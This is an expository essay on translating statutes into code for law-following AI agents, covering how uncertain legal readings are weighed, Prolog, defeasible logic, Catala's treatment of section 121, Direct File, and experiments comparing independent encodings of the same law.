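Suppose a statute forbids a shop to "sell" customer records. The shop's AI agent proposes to send its records to a contractor, which will analyse them for the shop and in return may use them to improve its own software. No court has ruled on such a deal, and lawyers think one of three readings must be correct:

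- Reading A, with probability 0.40: a sale is any exchange for something of value. The transfer is forbidden.
- Reading B, with probability 0.35: a sale requires payment in money. The transfer is permitted.
- Reading C, with probability 0.25: a sale is any exchange for something of value, except one with a contractor that is working for the shop. The transfer is permitted.

The probability that the transfer is lawful is the sum for the readings that permit it, 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

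| Standard | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single most probable reading | A, at 0.40, is ahead of B and C | Forbidden |
| More likely than not | 0.60 is above 0.50 | Permitted |
| 90 percent threshold | 0.60 is below 0.90 | Forbidden |
| All readings | A forbids the transfer | Forbidden |

Reading A is the most probable single reading, and it forbids the transfer. B and C permit it for different reasons, and together they are more probable than A. An engineer normally encodes only one reading and would probably choose A, which would make the agent too cautious. If A permitted the transfer and B and C forbade it, the same method would certify an act that was 60 percent likely to be illegal, even though every step of the proof was valid.

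An engineer could instead encode all three readings with their probabilities and prove that the agent acts only when the combined probability of the readings that permit the action reaches the threshold. But the proof would take those probabilities as given. If a lawyer raised the probability of reading A from 0.40 to 0.55, the transfer would fail the "more likely than not" test, even though the statute and the code were unchanged.

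The three readings could also support a good-faith defence of either decision. By Wood LLP's conventional figure of 40 percent, there might even be substantial authority on both sides, which the tax regulation expressly allows.

### When every option breaks some reading

The all-readings test suits a cautious designer when the agent can decline to act and nobody has a legal right to its help, but it can fail when the law also requires action.

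Imagine an AI agent that handles messages for a clinic. A patient writes that he will hurt his neighbour. One statute requires the clinic to warn anyone who faces a "serious" threat. Another forbids it to disclose a patient's messages unless the danger is "imminent". It is debatable whether the message meets either description, which gives four combinations:

| Reading of the two statutes | Warn the neighbour | Stay silent |
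|---|---|---|
| Serious and imminent | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Serious but not imminent | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Not serious but imminent | Lawful | Lawful |
| Neither | Unlawful | Lawful |

Each option is unlawful on at least one combination, so the all-readings test permits none of them. The duties conflict only in the second row. In the other three rows, the agent has a lawful option, but the test still rejects it.

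A high threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose the message is serious with probability 0.7 and imminent with probability 0.8. Warning is then lawful with probability 0.8 and silence with probability 0.3, so a 90 percent threshold rules out both, while a "more likely than not" standard would allow the warning. Referring the question to a lawyer is often best, but the agent stays silent while it waits for a reply. Any strict standard therefore needs a fallback for when no option passes. The agent could take the option most likely to be lawful, perhaps giving more weight to the duty whose breach would do more harm. A gate that can only block actions cannot make the agent give a warning if silence is the greater risk.

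### Who would choose the standard

Writers on law-following AI have not agreed on a standard for compliance. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect obedience, and they think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve, but they do not say how much risk of illegality an agent may take. Their report on the 2025 workshop suggests basing an agent's judgments on predicted court decisions, but notes that a prediction alone lacks the explanation that legal institutions rely on. Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should determine which jurisdiction's law an agent follows. The same question arises about who should set the compliance standard.

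If nobody else decides what counts as compliance, the developer does, by choosing which reading of the law to encode or how sure the agent must be that an action is lawful. A developer has some claim to set a standard stricter than the law demands, but much less claim to set a lenient one, because the standard divides the risk of legal error between the agent's principal and the people its actions may harm.

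A legislature has the best claim to make that division, and the tax rules show that one can. Congress once required preparers to believe that an undisclosed position was more likely than not correct, a much stricter test than their clients faced. In 2008 it replaced that test with the "substantial authority" standard, as Foster Garvey's *New Bailout Law Bails Out More Than Just Financial Institutions* explains. Agencies can fill in the details, though sometimes slowly. Raskolnikov reports that US tax officials took ten years and three attempts to define "substantial business activities" for companies moving abroad, before settling on a fixed test of 25 percent of staff, pay, assets and income.

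Courts would still decide what the law means, but AI agents would give each decision a wider effect. If every law-following agent immediately adopted one trial judge's interpretation, a mistake in it would spread much further than it does among people, who learn of rulings slowly and often dispute them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing such agents. They leave open the harder problem of how such agents should treat the president's interpretations of law, which can bind the US executive branch. A statute requiring the branch's AI agents to refuse some of those interpretations might intrude on the president's power to issue them.

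## How a statute is turned into code

Once an engineer has chosen a provision and settled on a reading of it, someone has to write that reading in a formal language. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) describes an early large attempt. In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages without expert legal help. The team put the complete encoding at about 500 rules.

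### The British Nationality Act as a program

Under the Act's first provision, a person born in the United Kingdom is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, one parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. The birth must fall on or after the day the Act came into force, 1 January 1983. As a formula, where *x* is the person, *y* the date of birth, *z* a parent and ∨ means "or":

BornInUK(*x*, *y*) ∧ *y* ≥ 1 January 1983 ∧ Parent(*z*, *x*) ∧ (Citizen(*z*, *y*) ∨ Settled(*z*, *y*)) → Citizen(*x*)

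The team wrote its rules for Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of rules, each with one conclusion and any number of conditions. Prolog works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and checks the rule's conditions one by one. Some conditions have rules of their own, which it checks in the same way. When it reaches something no rule defines, such as Peter's date of birth, it prompts the user for it.

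The first version of the formula had to be revised to fit other parts of the Act. A later subsection covered children who were not citizens "by virtue of" the earlier ones, so the program had to record when somebody became a citizen and under which subsection. The Act also counted a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and another section allowed a child born outside marriage to become legitimate when the parents married. Because a man could therefore become a parent after the child's birth, every rule that used the word "parent" had to refer to a parent on a given date.

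Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error. They wrote that a mathematician can derive theorems rigorously from axioms but has no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms. An encoded statute is a set of axioms, so the same limit applies to it.

"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" leaves vague terms to the user. The Act does not define "good character" or "sufficient knowledge of English", so the program assumes that such a condition holds and gives a qualified answer: Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. These are input terms, like the tax office's "reasonable excuse". Some input terms look more factual than they are. For example, one rule depends on whether a person had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, which requires applying that second statute.

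### What negation as failure assumes

Exceptions require a way to express "not". Prolog treats "not *Q*" as true when every attempt to show *Q* has failed, which logicians call negation as failure. This relies on the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false. It usually suits exceptions, because the general rule should stand if nobody can show that an exception applies.

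Negation as failure works badly when the rules are incomplete. If another statute offered a further route to citizenship, the program would report the people who had used that route as non-citizens. *The Treatment*, a paper on negation from the same project, describes the general problem that negation as failure turns the coder's "if" into "if and only if", whether or not anyone intended it.

The provision on abandoned babies shows how this can reverse what the Act provides. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a citizen or settled parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot show that either one qualifies, so by negation as failure it treats "no parent qualifies" as true. It then takes the contrary as shown and denies the baby citizenship. The two negatives need different treatment, since "unless" means that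 nobody has shown the contrary, while "the contrary" means that neither parent actually qualifies. The team avoided the problem by having the program ask directly about the parents' status, and only after someone has identified them both.

### Four steps, from words to ranked rules

Later researchers have tried to make coding legislation more systematic. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) divides the process into four steps and applies them to the Australian Copyright Act 1968. Under section 31, copyright in a literary work includes the exclusive right to reproduce the work in a material form.

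The coder first chooses the atoms, which are true-or-false statements that contain no "and", "or" or "if", such as "copyright subsists in the work" or "the person reproduces the work". Section 31 mentions a right but not its holder, so the coder has to add a person who owns the copyright.

In the second step, the coder marks obligations and permissions. "Exclusive right" contains both, because the owner may reproduce the work and everyone else must not. Other provisions only define words, and the coder marks them as definitions. In the third step, the coder arranges the atoms into if-then rules, here one for owners and one for everyone else.

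The last step is to write the rules in a logic that can handle exceptions. Section 40 permits fair dealing with a work for research. A student who copies a chapter for her thesis meets the conditions of the ban, because she doesn't own the copyright, but she may also meet those of the permission. In classical logic, as Grimmelmann explains, no further information can remove a conclusion once it is established, so the coder would have to write every exception into the ban itself.

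Defeasible deontic logic avoids this. "Deontic" means concerned with obligation and permission, and the logic has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. A literary work is a work.
- A defeasible rule holds unless contrary evidence or a stronger rule defeats it. The ban on copying is one.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. Signs that the student had the owner's licence, for instance, might block the conclusion that she copied unlawfully without proving that she had permission.

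A priority relation, written >, ranks rules that conflict. With O for "obligatory", P for "permitted" and ⇒ for a defeasible rule, the example becomes:

*r*31: Copyright(*w*) ∧ Literary(*w*) ∧ ¬Owns(*p*, *w*) ⇒ O ¬Reproduce(*p*, *w*)

*r*40: Literary(*w*) ∧ FairDealing(*p*, *w*) ∧ Research(*p*, *w*) ⇒ P Reproduce(*p*, *w*)

*r*40 > *r*31

To establish that the student may copy, the software finds a rule with that conclusion and collects every rule for the opposite conclusion. For each opposing rule, it must then show that one of the rule's conditions is false or that the rule is weaker. Here *r*31 applies, but *r*40 outranks it, so she may copy the chapter. Without the third line, the software would reach neither conclusion. Whether her copying was *fair* remains an input term, although a court would probably spend most of its time on that question.

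The same paper appears to contain an encoding error. Section 31 begins "unless the contrary intention appears", a phrase drafters use so that a defined word can have a different meaning elsewhere in the Act. The paper instead encodes it as a condition on copyright itself, with a rule that copyright does not subsist in a work if the opposite intention appears.

### Default logic and Catala

Tax and benefit laws consist mostly of amounts and conditions rather than duties, and a simpler treatment of exceptions is often enough for them. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, presented a programming language designed for such laws. Catala uses a form of default logic, in which a conclusion follows from its precondition as long as nothing known rules it out. A definition in Catala comes down to an expression of this shape:

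⟨ exceptions | condition :– result ⟩

The program evaluates all the exceptions first. If exactly one yields a value, that value is the answer. If two or more do, the program stops and reports a conflict. If none does, the program returns the result when the condition is true, and no value when it is false. An exception can have its own exceptions, nested in the same way.

Statutes tend to state the general rule first and modify it later, sometimes several pages later, whereas a programmer normally lists the special cases first and finishes with "otherwise". In Catala, the coder can leave the general rule where the statute puts it and attach each exception at the paragraph that creates it. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing Catala programs, argues for keeping the statute's order on the grounds that any departure from the original text amounts to a reinterpretation, which is a job for lawyers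 and not programmers.

### Section 121, worked through

Merigoux and colleagues use section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code as their main example. It lets people who sell their home leave some or all of the profit out of their taxable income. The parts needed here are:

- (a) The seller may exclude the gain after owning the home, and using it as a principal residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale.
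- (b)(1) The exclusion may not exceed $250,000.
- (b)(2)(A) On a joint return the limit is $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use test, and (b)(3) disqualifies neither.
- (b)(2)(B) On any other joint return, the limit is the sum of the limits to which each spouse would be entitled if they had not married. Each spouse gets credit for the time the other owned the home.
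- (b)(3) Subsection (a) does not apply if the seller used it for another sale within the previous two years.

Write *A* for "the conditions of (b)(2)(A) hold", and *L*₁ and *L*₂ for the two spouses' separate limits. The limit on the exclusion is then:

Limit = ⟨ ⟨ | *A* :– 500,000 ⟩, ⟨ | Joint ∧ ¬*A* :– *L*₁ + *L*₂ ⟩ | true :– 250,000 ⟩

The two exceptions cannot conflict, because one requires *A* and the other requires its opposite. If subsection (a) applies, the seller excludes the gain or the limit, whichever is smaller.

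For example, a married couple files jointly and sells their house at a gain of $600,000. Both have owned it and lived in it for three years, and neither has sold another home recently. *A* is true, so the limit is $500,000. They exclude $500,000, and the remaining $100,000 counts as income.

Now suppose one of them moved in only a year before the sale. *A* requires both spouses to pass the use test, so it is false and the fallback in (B) applies. The spouse who lived there for three years has a separate limit of $250,000. The other could not have excluded anything as an unmarried seller, so *L*₂ is 0. The couple's limit is $250,000 + $0 = $250,000, and $350,000 counts as income.

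Even this short calculation is easy to code incorrectly. Paragraph (b)(1) caps every seller's exclusion at $250,000, including a seller who has nothing to exclude. The Catala tutorial likewise defines a single person's cap as a flat $250,000 and leaves the fallback to separate code. A coder who wrote the fallback by adding two of those caps would get $500,000 and count only $100,000 as income. But the word "entitled" in (B) indicates that the second spouse's cap should be zero.

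In a third couple, both spouses pass the ownership and use tests. They bought and moved into the house a little over two years ago, then sold their old home 18 months ago and excluded that gain under section 121. Under paragraph (b)(3), subsection (a) therefore does not apply to either of them, and the whole $600,000 counts as income. A coder could easily put this exception in the wrong place, because (b)(3) appears under the heading "Limitations", among paragraphs that adjust the dollar limit. If the coder attaches it only to the $500,000 limit, *A* is false but subsection (a) still applies. The fallback then gives $250,000 + $250,000, and the couple wrongly exclude $500,000.

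The table compares the correct encoding with three faulty ones. The figures are the part of the $600,000 gain that counts as income.

| Encoding | Both spouses qualify | One fails the use test | Both excluded a gain 18 months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions placed correctly | $100,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 |
| The $250,000 limit outranks the exceptions | $350,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 |
| The $500,000 limit attached to every joint return | $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
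| (b)(3) attached to the $500,000 limit instead of (a) | $100,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 |

Each faulty version gives the right answer for two of the three couples, so a reviewer who tried only one couple could easily miss the fault. Catala's conflict check doesn't catch the fault either. If the coder forgot to mark the $500,000 limit as an exception, the program would stop at the first couple, because two limits would apply with no ranking between them. In the faulty versions, the coder has ranked everything, but wrongly, so the program runs without reporting an error.

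### Choices the text leaves to the coder

A coder has to settle, for every case, details that a human reader could skip when they make no difference to the case at hand. The statute often gives no instruction on how to settle them.

Encodings differ in how they handle missing facts. Negation as failure counts an unknown fact as false. Catala likewise treats a yes-or-no condition as false until a rule makes it true, but it stops if it needs a date or an amount that nobody has supplied. In a third design, the software works out which missing facts could still change the result and asks only for those. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this design in Direct File, a free service that let some taxpayers file their federal returns online. *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology* (Thomas, Given and Zucker, 2026) explains it using the child test for the earned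 income tax credit. The child must live with the claimant and must also be under 19, a full-time student under 24, or disabled. If the child is 17, the software asks where she lives but not whether she is a student. If the taxpayer then corrects the child's age to 22, the software asks that too.

These designs can favour different people. A program that treats unknown facts as false may deny citizenship to an abandoned baby, but it would give the section 121 exclusion to a seller who does not disclose an earlier sale.

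Dates cause trouble even in provisions that look purely numerical. Catala has no built-in year, so the coder must decide what "two years" means. Merigoux and colleagues use 730 days, relying on a Treasury regulation that fixes a year at 365 days for this section. Because 2024 was a leap year, a seller who moves in on 1 March 2023 and leaves 730 days later meets the two-year requirement one day before the second anniversary. Direct File needed two definitions of being 65, because a single definition would be wrong for either the standard deduction or the earned income tax credit. Its former technical lead, who blogs as alexthemark, explains in *Direct File is open source* that a person who turned 65 on 1 January 2025 was already 65 in the 2024 tax year for the deduction but still 64 for the credit, and that both results benefit the taxpayer.

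Rounding is a smaller matter, but it affects many people. If a statute doesn't specify whether to round before or after adding, the coder decides. For example, if a benefit has three parts of $10.40 each and the agency pays in whole dollars, rounding each part gives $30, while rounding the total of $31.20 gives $31.

Cross-references can be explicit or implicit. PL Lab's *Formalizing the Code* (2018), a set of reading notes on an article by Lawsky, gives an explicit example from corporate tax, where "control" has the meaning "defined in section 368(c)". Other provisions rely on earlier language without citing it, and the coder has to notice the connection. A reference may also be to a statute as it stood at a particular time. The British Nationality Act refers to the Immigration Act 1971 "as then in force", so the encoding needs an old version of the 1971 Act. Even after the coder has found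 the relevant provisions, they may not fit together. Marks (2026) notes in *SSRN Review & Roundup* that the tax code has gaps and overlapping provisions.

Hypothetical conditions are harder still. The British Act has a clause about a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". Sergot and colleagues handled such clauses by writing a second set of rules for people who had died but otherwise met the conditions. They found this extremely tedious, and thought the main difficulty was working out what the drafter had intended. Section 121 has a similar clause for surviving spouses, so the program must apply the joint-return test to the facts as they stood immediately before the death.

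### The case that encoding makes the choices visible

Supporters of encoding see these difficulties as a reason to do it. An official who calculates by hand may never notice making an assumption about leap years, but in Catala that assumption is written as the number 730, on a line that anyone can find and dispute. Merigoux and colleagues recommend placing each paragraph of the statute directly above its code so that a reviewer can compare the two. Sergot and colleagues also wanted their rules to resemble the Act, to increase confidence in their accuracy and make them easier to update when the law changed.

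Someone who understands the law has to make the comparison. Catala's developers recommend that a programmer who knows the language transcribe the statute with a legal expert's help. They designed the notation with lawyers, who preferred long English keywords to the compact symbols that programmers like. Pairing is a sensible precaution against what Lawsky discusses as "epistemic trespassing", in which people competent in one field pass judgement in another. A different pair might still make different choices.

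Merigoux and colleagues write that an executable version "obviates the need for an expert legal interpretation" of what the text leaves implicit. This is true for finding out what the coders decided, but a reader still needs an expert to check whether they decided correctly, for example whether the regulation fixes the year at 365 days. The developers have also used a proof assistant called F* to prove that the core steps of Catala's compiler, which turns code into a form that a computer can run, are correct. This means that those steps do not change the coder's reading of the statute, whether or not that reading is right.

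Encoding can also help before a law is passed. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the British Act did not cover an abandoned baby whose parents turn up later and prove not to qualify, and officials who had worked on the Act thought the program could help with drafting. An essay in *LSPR's Blog Symposium on "Rules as Code"* (Law School Policy Review, 2025) accepts that legislation written with coding in mind might leave coders less to fill in, but argues that less is at stake than people commonly assume.

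Direct File is the best test of these hopes on a working system. The IRS published its code in 2025, and Lawsky examined it in *Direct File as Formalization* (2026). She considers it an extraordinary accomplishment, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Pittsburgh Tax Review Symposium* (2026). The code reveals choices that were only implicit in the government's forms and instructions, and others can build tools on it that explain the law to people who cannot program.

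But she also finds that Direct File encodes tax forms and informal guidance, for the particular purpose of preparing returns, rather than the statute and regulations. The project's own description, in IRS's *Direct File*, says that the service interprets the Internal Revenue Code as plain-language questions. But the rule about 65th birthdays supports Lawsky's account, because the note beside that code cites an IRS publication and not a section of the statute. Lawsky (2020) argued in *Form as Formalization* that commercial programs such as TurboTax also encode the forms rather than the law.

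Officials turned the statute into forms and guidance, and engineers turned those into code, so anyone judging a claim of compliance has two translations to check. This may be acceptable for a tax office, which wrote the forms and will apply them, but a court does not have to agree with the office's reading of the statute.

IRS lawyers checked the wording of every question in Direct File, and the team kept 161 complete sample returns to test the program, which contained 3,030 separate facts by the time of publication. The engineers also built a page that showed every screen at once to help the lawyers and designers. But Thomas and colleagues, who interviewed people working on Direct File and similar services, report that reviewers notice a mistake on a screen more easily than a missing question. An exception that nobody encoded doesn't appear in the code, so a reviewer can find the omission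 only by starting from the statute and looking for each of its provisions in the program.

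## What happens when several people encode the same law

A reviewer who checks code against a statute sees the coder's reading, and may accept a choice she would not have made herself. A more demanding check is to have several people encode the same provision independently. If their encodings differ, either somebody has made a mistake or the text allows more than one encoding.

Two encodings of the same law can match in wording, meaning or output. Suppose a library's rules require a borrower who loses or damages a book to pay for it.

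- Two encodings agree in wording if they use the same terms and the same rules. One coder might write a single rule for "loses or damages", and another might write a separate rule for each word. Software that compares the text would count these as different, although they mean the same.
- They agree in meaning if they would give the same result in every possible case. Wording is a poor guide to this. Two coders might both write Damages(*p*, *b*), although only one of them counts pencil notes as damage.
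- They agree in output if they give the same answers in the cases that someone has tried. A coder who thought that only deliberate damage counted would agree with the others until somebody tried a case of accidental damage.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Speed limits are the usual example of a law that is easy to encode. Shay, Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in 2013 in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, now a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. A sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers each independently wrote a program to find the violations and issue mock tickets. They had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, an account of the experiment on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

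Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one offence, a question that a police officer with a speed gun seldom faces. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second on a road with a 65 mph limit, and a car does 68 mph for a minute, slows to below the limit, and later does 72 mph for half a minute. Programs that use the same readings and the same limit can still issue different numbers of tickets. A program that issues one ticket per reading issues 90, while one that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as a single offence issues two. If the second program also ignores anything less than 5 mph over the limit, it issues one ticket, and with a margin of 10 mph it issues none.

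Only the question about counting offences concerns a gap in the law. A driver doing 68 has broken a limit of 65, and an officer who ignores it is exercising discretion over enforcement, not reinterpreting the statute. There are good reasons to allow such a margin. In the experiment, for example, hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it.

The programmers also worked under different instructions. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that they were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The researchers told one group to apply "the letter of the law". They gave another a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and explained it in a spoken briefing. Some of the range in results may therefore come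 from these instructions rather than from what the bare text left open.

Some students, especially in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one said no, and the exception wanted a back door in the code for herself.

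Punishing speeding is harder to encode than obeying the limit. An engineer whose car must stay at or below 65 does not need to know how many tickets a driver should get for spending a minute at 68. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against automatic enforcement than against proving that a car keeps to the limit. Shay and colleagues suggested that the responsible legislature or police body draft a software specification and test programs rigorously. This would probably make the programs agree, but only because someone with authority had already made the choices.

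### Shared terms and different rules in copyright law

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) compared how three legally trained research assistants translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act 1968 into a language based on defeasible deontic logic. The assistants had already worked together on a coding project. In the first week, they each encoded four exceptions that permit fair dealing with a work, for example for research or news reporting, and could not communicate with one another. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of terms, then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright is, which works have it and what infringes it. They had up to seven and a half hours for each week's coding.

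Software then compared the text of each pair of encodings. It calculated similarity as the number of items the two coders shared, divided by the average number they had written. If one coder defines 50 terms, another defines 70, and they have 12 in common, the similarity is 12 ÷ 60 = 20 percent.

The average similarity between the coders' terms rose from 4.27 percent in the first week to 57.64 percent in the second, while the average for whole rules rose only from 0 to 1.01 percent. The paper's introduction describes the first pair of figures as covering "encoded rules", but its table of results shows that they cover only the terms. The coders had come to share a vocabulary but still wrote almost no identical rules. The rise for terms is also less impressive than it looks, because in the second week the coders had a common list to copy from.

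The three coders' encodings scored zero for similarity, but much of the difference was in naming and style. Working by hand, the researchers standardised capital letters and tenses, removed words such as "the", and repaired some rules that would not run. This raised the similarity of rules to 16.85 percent for the first week and 38.72 percent for the second. The coders had also divided up the text differently. For the research exception, one used a single term for "research or study", while another used narrower terms that separated research from study and lecturing from teaching.

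Other differences affected the meaning. Section 40(2) lists five matters "to which regard shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, and the third wrote them as plain statements, which removed the duty to consider them. In the rules that the paper prints, one coder included all five matters and the other two left out how substantial the copied part is, though they may have dealt with it elsewhere. Omitting it could change the answer for a student who copied nearly a whole book.

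Two of the encodings would give different answers only when a fact is missing. Section 31 gives copyright owners an exclusive right over some commercial rentals, but not for computer programs. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule and a separate exception for computer programs that takes priority over the rule. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound, and they seem to give the same answer when the facts are complete. But in this logic, a rule applies only when the software has established every one of its conditions. If nobody has recorded whether a work is a computer program, the first version grants no right and the second does. A score based on text cannot distinguish this difference from one in capitalization.

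*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* tested its four-step method on the same Act. Eight law students in Dhaka, Bangladesh, received training and formed two groups of four, each producing one encoding. The groups encoded sections 31, 32 and 36 while the researchers monitored them, then encoded the four fair dealing exceptions and one more section unmonitored. Afterwards the researchers compared the encodings, counting terms and rules with the same meaning as matches even when their wording differed.

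| Experiment | Terms, as written | Terms, after adjustment | Rules, as written | Rules, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues, working alone | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Witt and colleagues, after agreeing on terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |
| Dhaka groups, working independently | 46.83% | 58.22% | 18.05% | 37.5% |
| Dhaka groups, with monitoring | 88.9% | 97.53% | 86.7% | 97.33% |

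The fairest comparison is between the coders who worked alone and the groups who worked independently, because they encoded nearly the same sections. The four-step method seems to have helped, although people in a group of four may also catch one another's mistakes. The adjusted figures are harder to compare. Although the follow-up presents both sets as agreement after matching by meaning, Witt and colleagues mostly tidied names and grammar. When the Dhaka groups worked independently, fewer than four in ten of their rules agreed, even after matching by meaning.

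The 86.7 percent for monitored work is the highest agreement on unadjusted rules in either experiment. It could mean that a good method leads different people to the same encoding, or that both groups followed the same advice from the researchers monitoring them. The monitored sections also differed from the ones the groups encoded independently, so monitoring may not explain the whole gap in agreement. The paper's sample encoding of section 31 misreads the phrase "unless the contrary intention appears". If the trainers used that sample as a model, both groups may have copied the mistake, which would have raised their agreement.

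The researchers partly blame the participants for the low independent scores. Some overlooked important points or misunderstood the structure of a provision, and none were native English speakers. Inexperience probably lowered the scores, but the coders in the earlier experiment were native speakers who had encoded legislation before, and none of their rules for nearly the same sections matched as written.

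Both studies score the text of the encodings. Neither measures how often two encodings would give the same answer about a particular student's photocopying, which is what matters to the student.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, did examine output. They asked 15 teams to build a web tool that questions people about their debts and predicts whether an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code applies to those debts. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six had a computer scientist and a law student with some professional experience. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel: debts for fraud and similar wrongs, domestic support such as child support, and student loans, unless repaying the loan would cause "undue hardship".

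Courts agree that these parts apply to each debt separately, so a woman who owes both child support and a student loan must still pay the child support but may have the loan cancelled. The researchers tested all 15 tools on imaginary debtors with different combinations of debts, and only two gave correct and complete advice.

Several teams thought that people who had committed fraud could escape the resulting debt by becoming students. A programmer in one pair said this "doesn't seem right", but thought it was what the text said. Other teams believed that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy. Their tools asked such users no further questions, so one with a student loan might never learn that she could ask for relief.

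The 13 failures include incomplete advice as well as wrong advice, so not all of them come from misreading the statute. Some teams understood it correctly but left out part of it when they built the tool.

One of the six mixed teams (17 percent) and one of the nine teams without a law student (11 percent) got the structure right. Escher and colleagues conclude that including a legal expert did not lower the error rate. The result isn't strong evidence that lawyers don't help, since with so few teams, one more success would have doubled the mixed teams' rate. The recordings of the teams at work are more informative. The law students made no mistakes when they discussed the statute directly, but the outlines and flowcharts they drew up for their partners left out cases. For example, one flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt.

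In another team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. His partner answered that any problem must be in the written outline, and they changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

The mixed team that succeeded worked together much more closely. The law student read out passages from court decisions, asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote the design in a form close to code. This was closer to the pairing that Catala's developers recommend than to how most of the mixed teams worked. In the other successful team, two computer scientists disagreed about whether the provisions depended on one another, until one looked up the section online and persuaded the other. Discussion seems to have helped both teams, but two successes are too few to show that it caused their success.

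"Undue hardship" is an open standard, like the "reasonable excuse" for a late tax return. Most US federal courts apply the Brunner test. It requires the debtor to prove that she could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two of the federal circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. The teams dealt with the phrase as follows:

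| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the phrase and left the user to decide | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored the exception, so no student loan qualifies | 1 | 0 |
| Made the courts' tests stricter and more exact | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Six tools repeated the phrase, but two people in identical circumstances could still answer the question differently and get different advice, which comparing only the code would not reveal.

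The law students recognised that the phrase "minimal standard of living" was open to interpretation, and all but one of them chose a sharper boundary than the courts use. Many replaced the phrase with the federal poverty line, about $30,000 for a household of four, although courts have cancelled loans for people who earned more. Another tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, whereas judges also allow for a little recreation or a pet. Three of the six teams used only the Brunner test, which is defensible because most courts must apply it, but making the test harsher was a greater error.

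These teams made the same kind of mistake without copying one another, because they shared a belief that computers need exact categories. Escher and colleagues suggest studying whether translation into code tends to make legal standards harsher in general, a question that one phrase in one statute cannot answer.

The coders' confidence did not help to identify the faulty tools either. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the six law students, were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases.

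Students wrote all of these tools in an afternoon, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate for professional software. Escher and colleagues compare the conditions to those at nonprofits and hackathons, and warn against applying the results to companies that have refined their products over decades. But a larger budget does not automatically prevent the problems behind these failures. Eight of the 13 faulty tools came from teams of computer scientists, most of whom misread the statute. The other five came from mixed teams, where the code often failed to reflect the law student's understanding.

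### Why agreement is not correctness

Even if more experienced coders encode a statute separately and their programs give the same answers in thousands of cases, the programs may still be wrong. Their agreement is strong evidence that they are right only if the coders are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

Engineers have relied on similar reasoning for safety-critical software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs.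 Most versions were very reliable on their own, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A small calculation shows how this can happen without any copying. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both programs fail together on one input in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that only 1 percent of the inputs are difficult, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each program still fails on one input in 1,000, because 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. But the chance that both fail on the same input is now:

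0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent failures. The programmers fail together because they found the same parts of the problem hard, even though they never communicated.

Statutes also have difficult parts where many coders could make the same error, such as the heading "Limitations" in section 121 of the US tax code. Several of the bankruptcy teams separately concluded that becoming a student cancels fraud debts. A majority vote of the 15 bankruptcy tools would be risky for a debtor with several kinds of debt, because 13 of the tools could not handle every combination.

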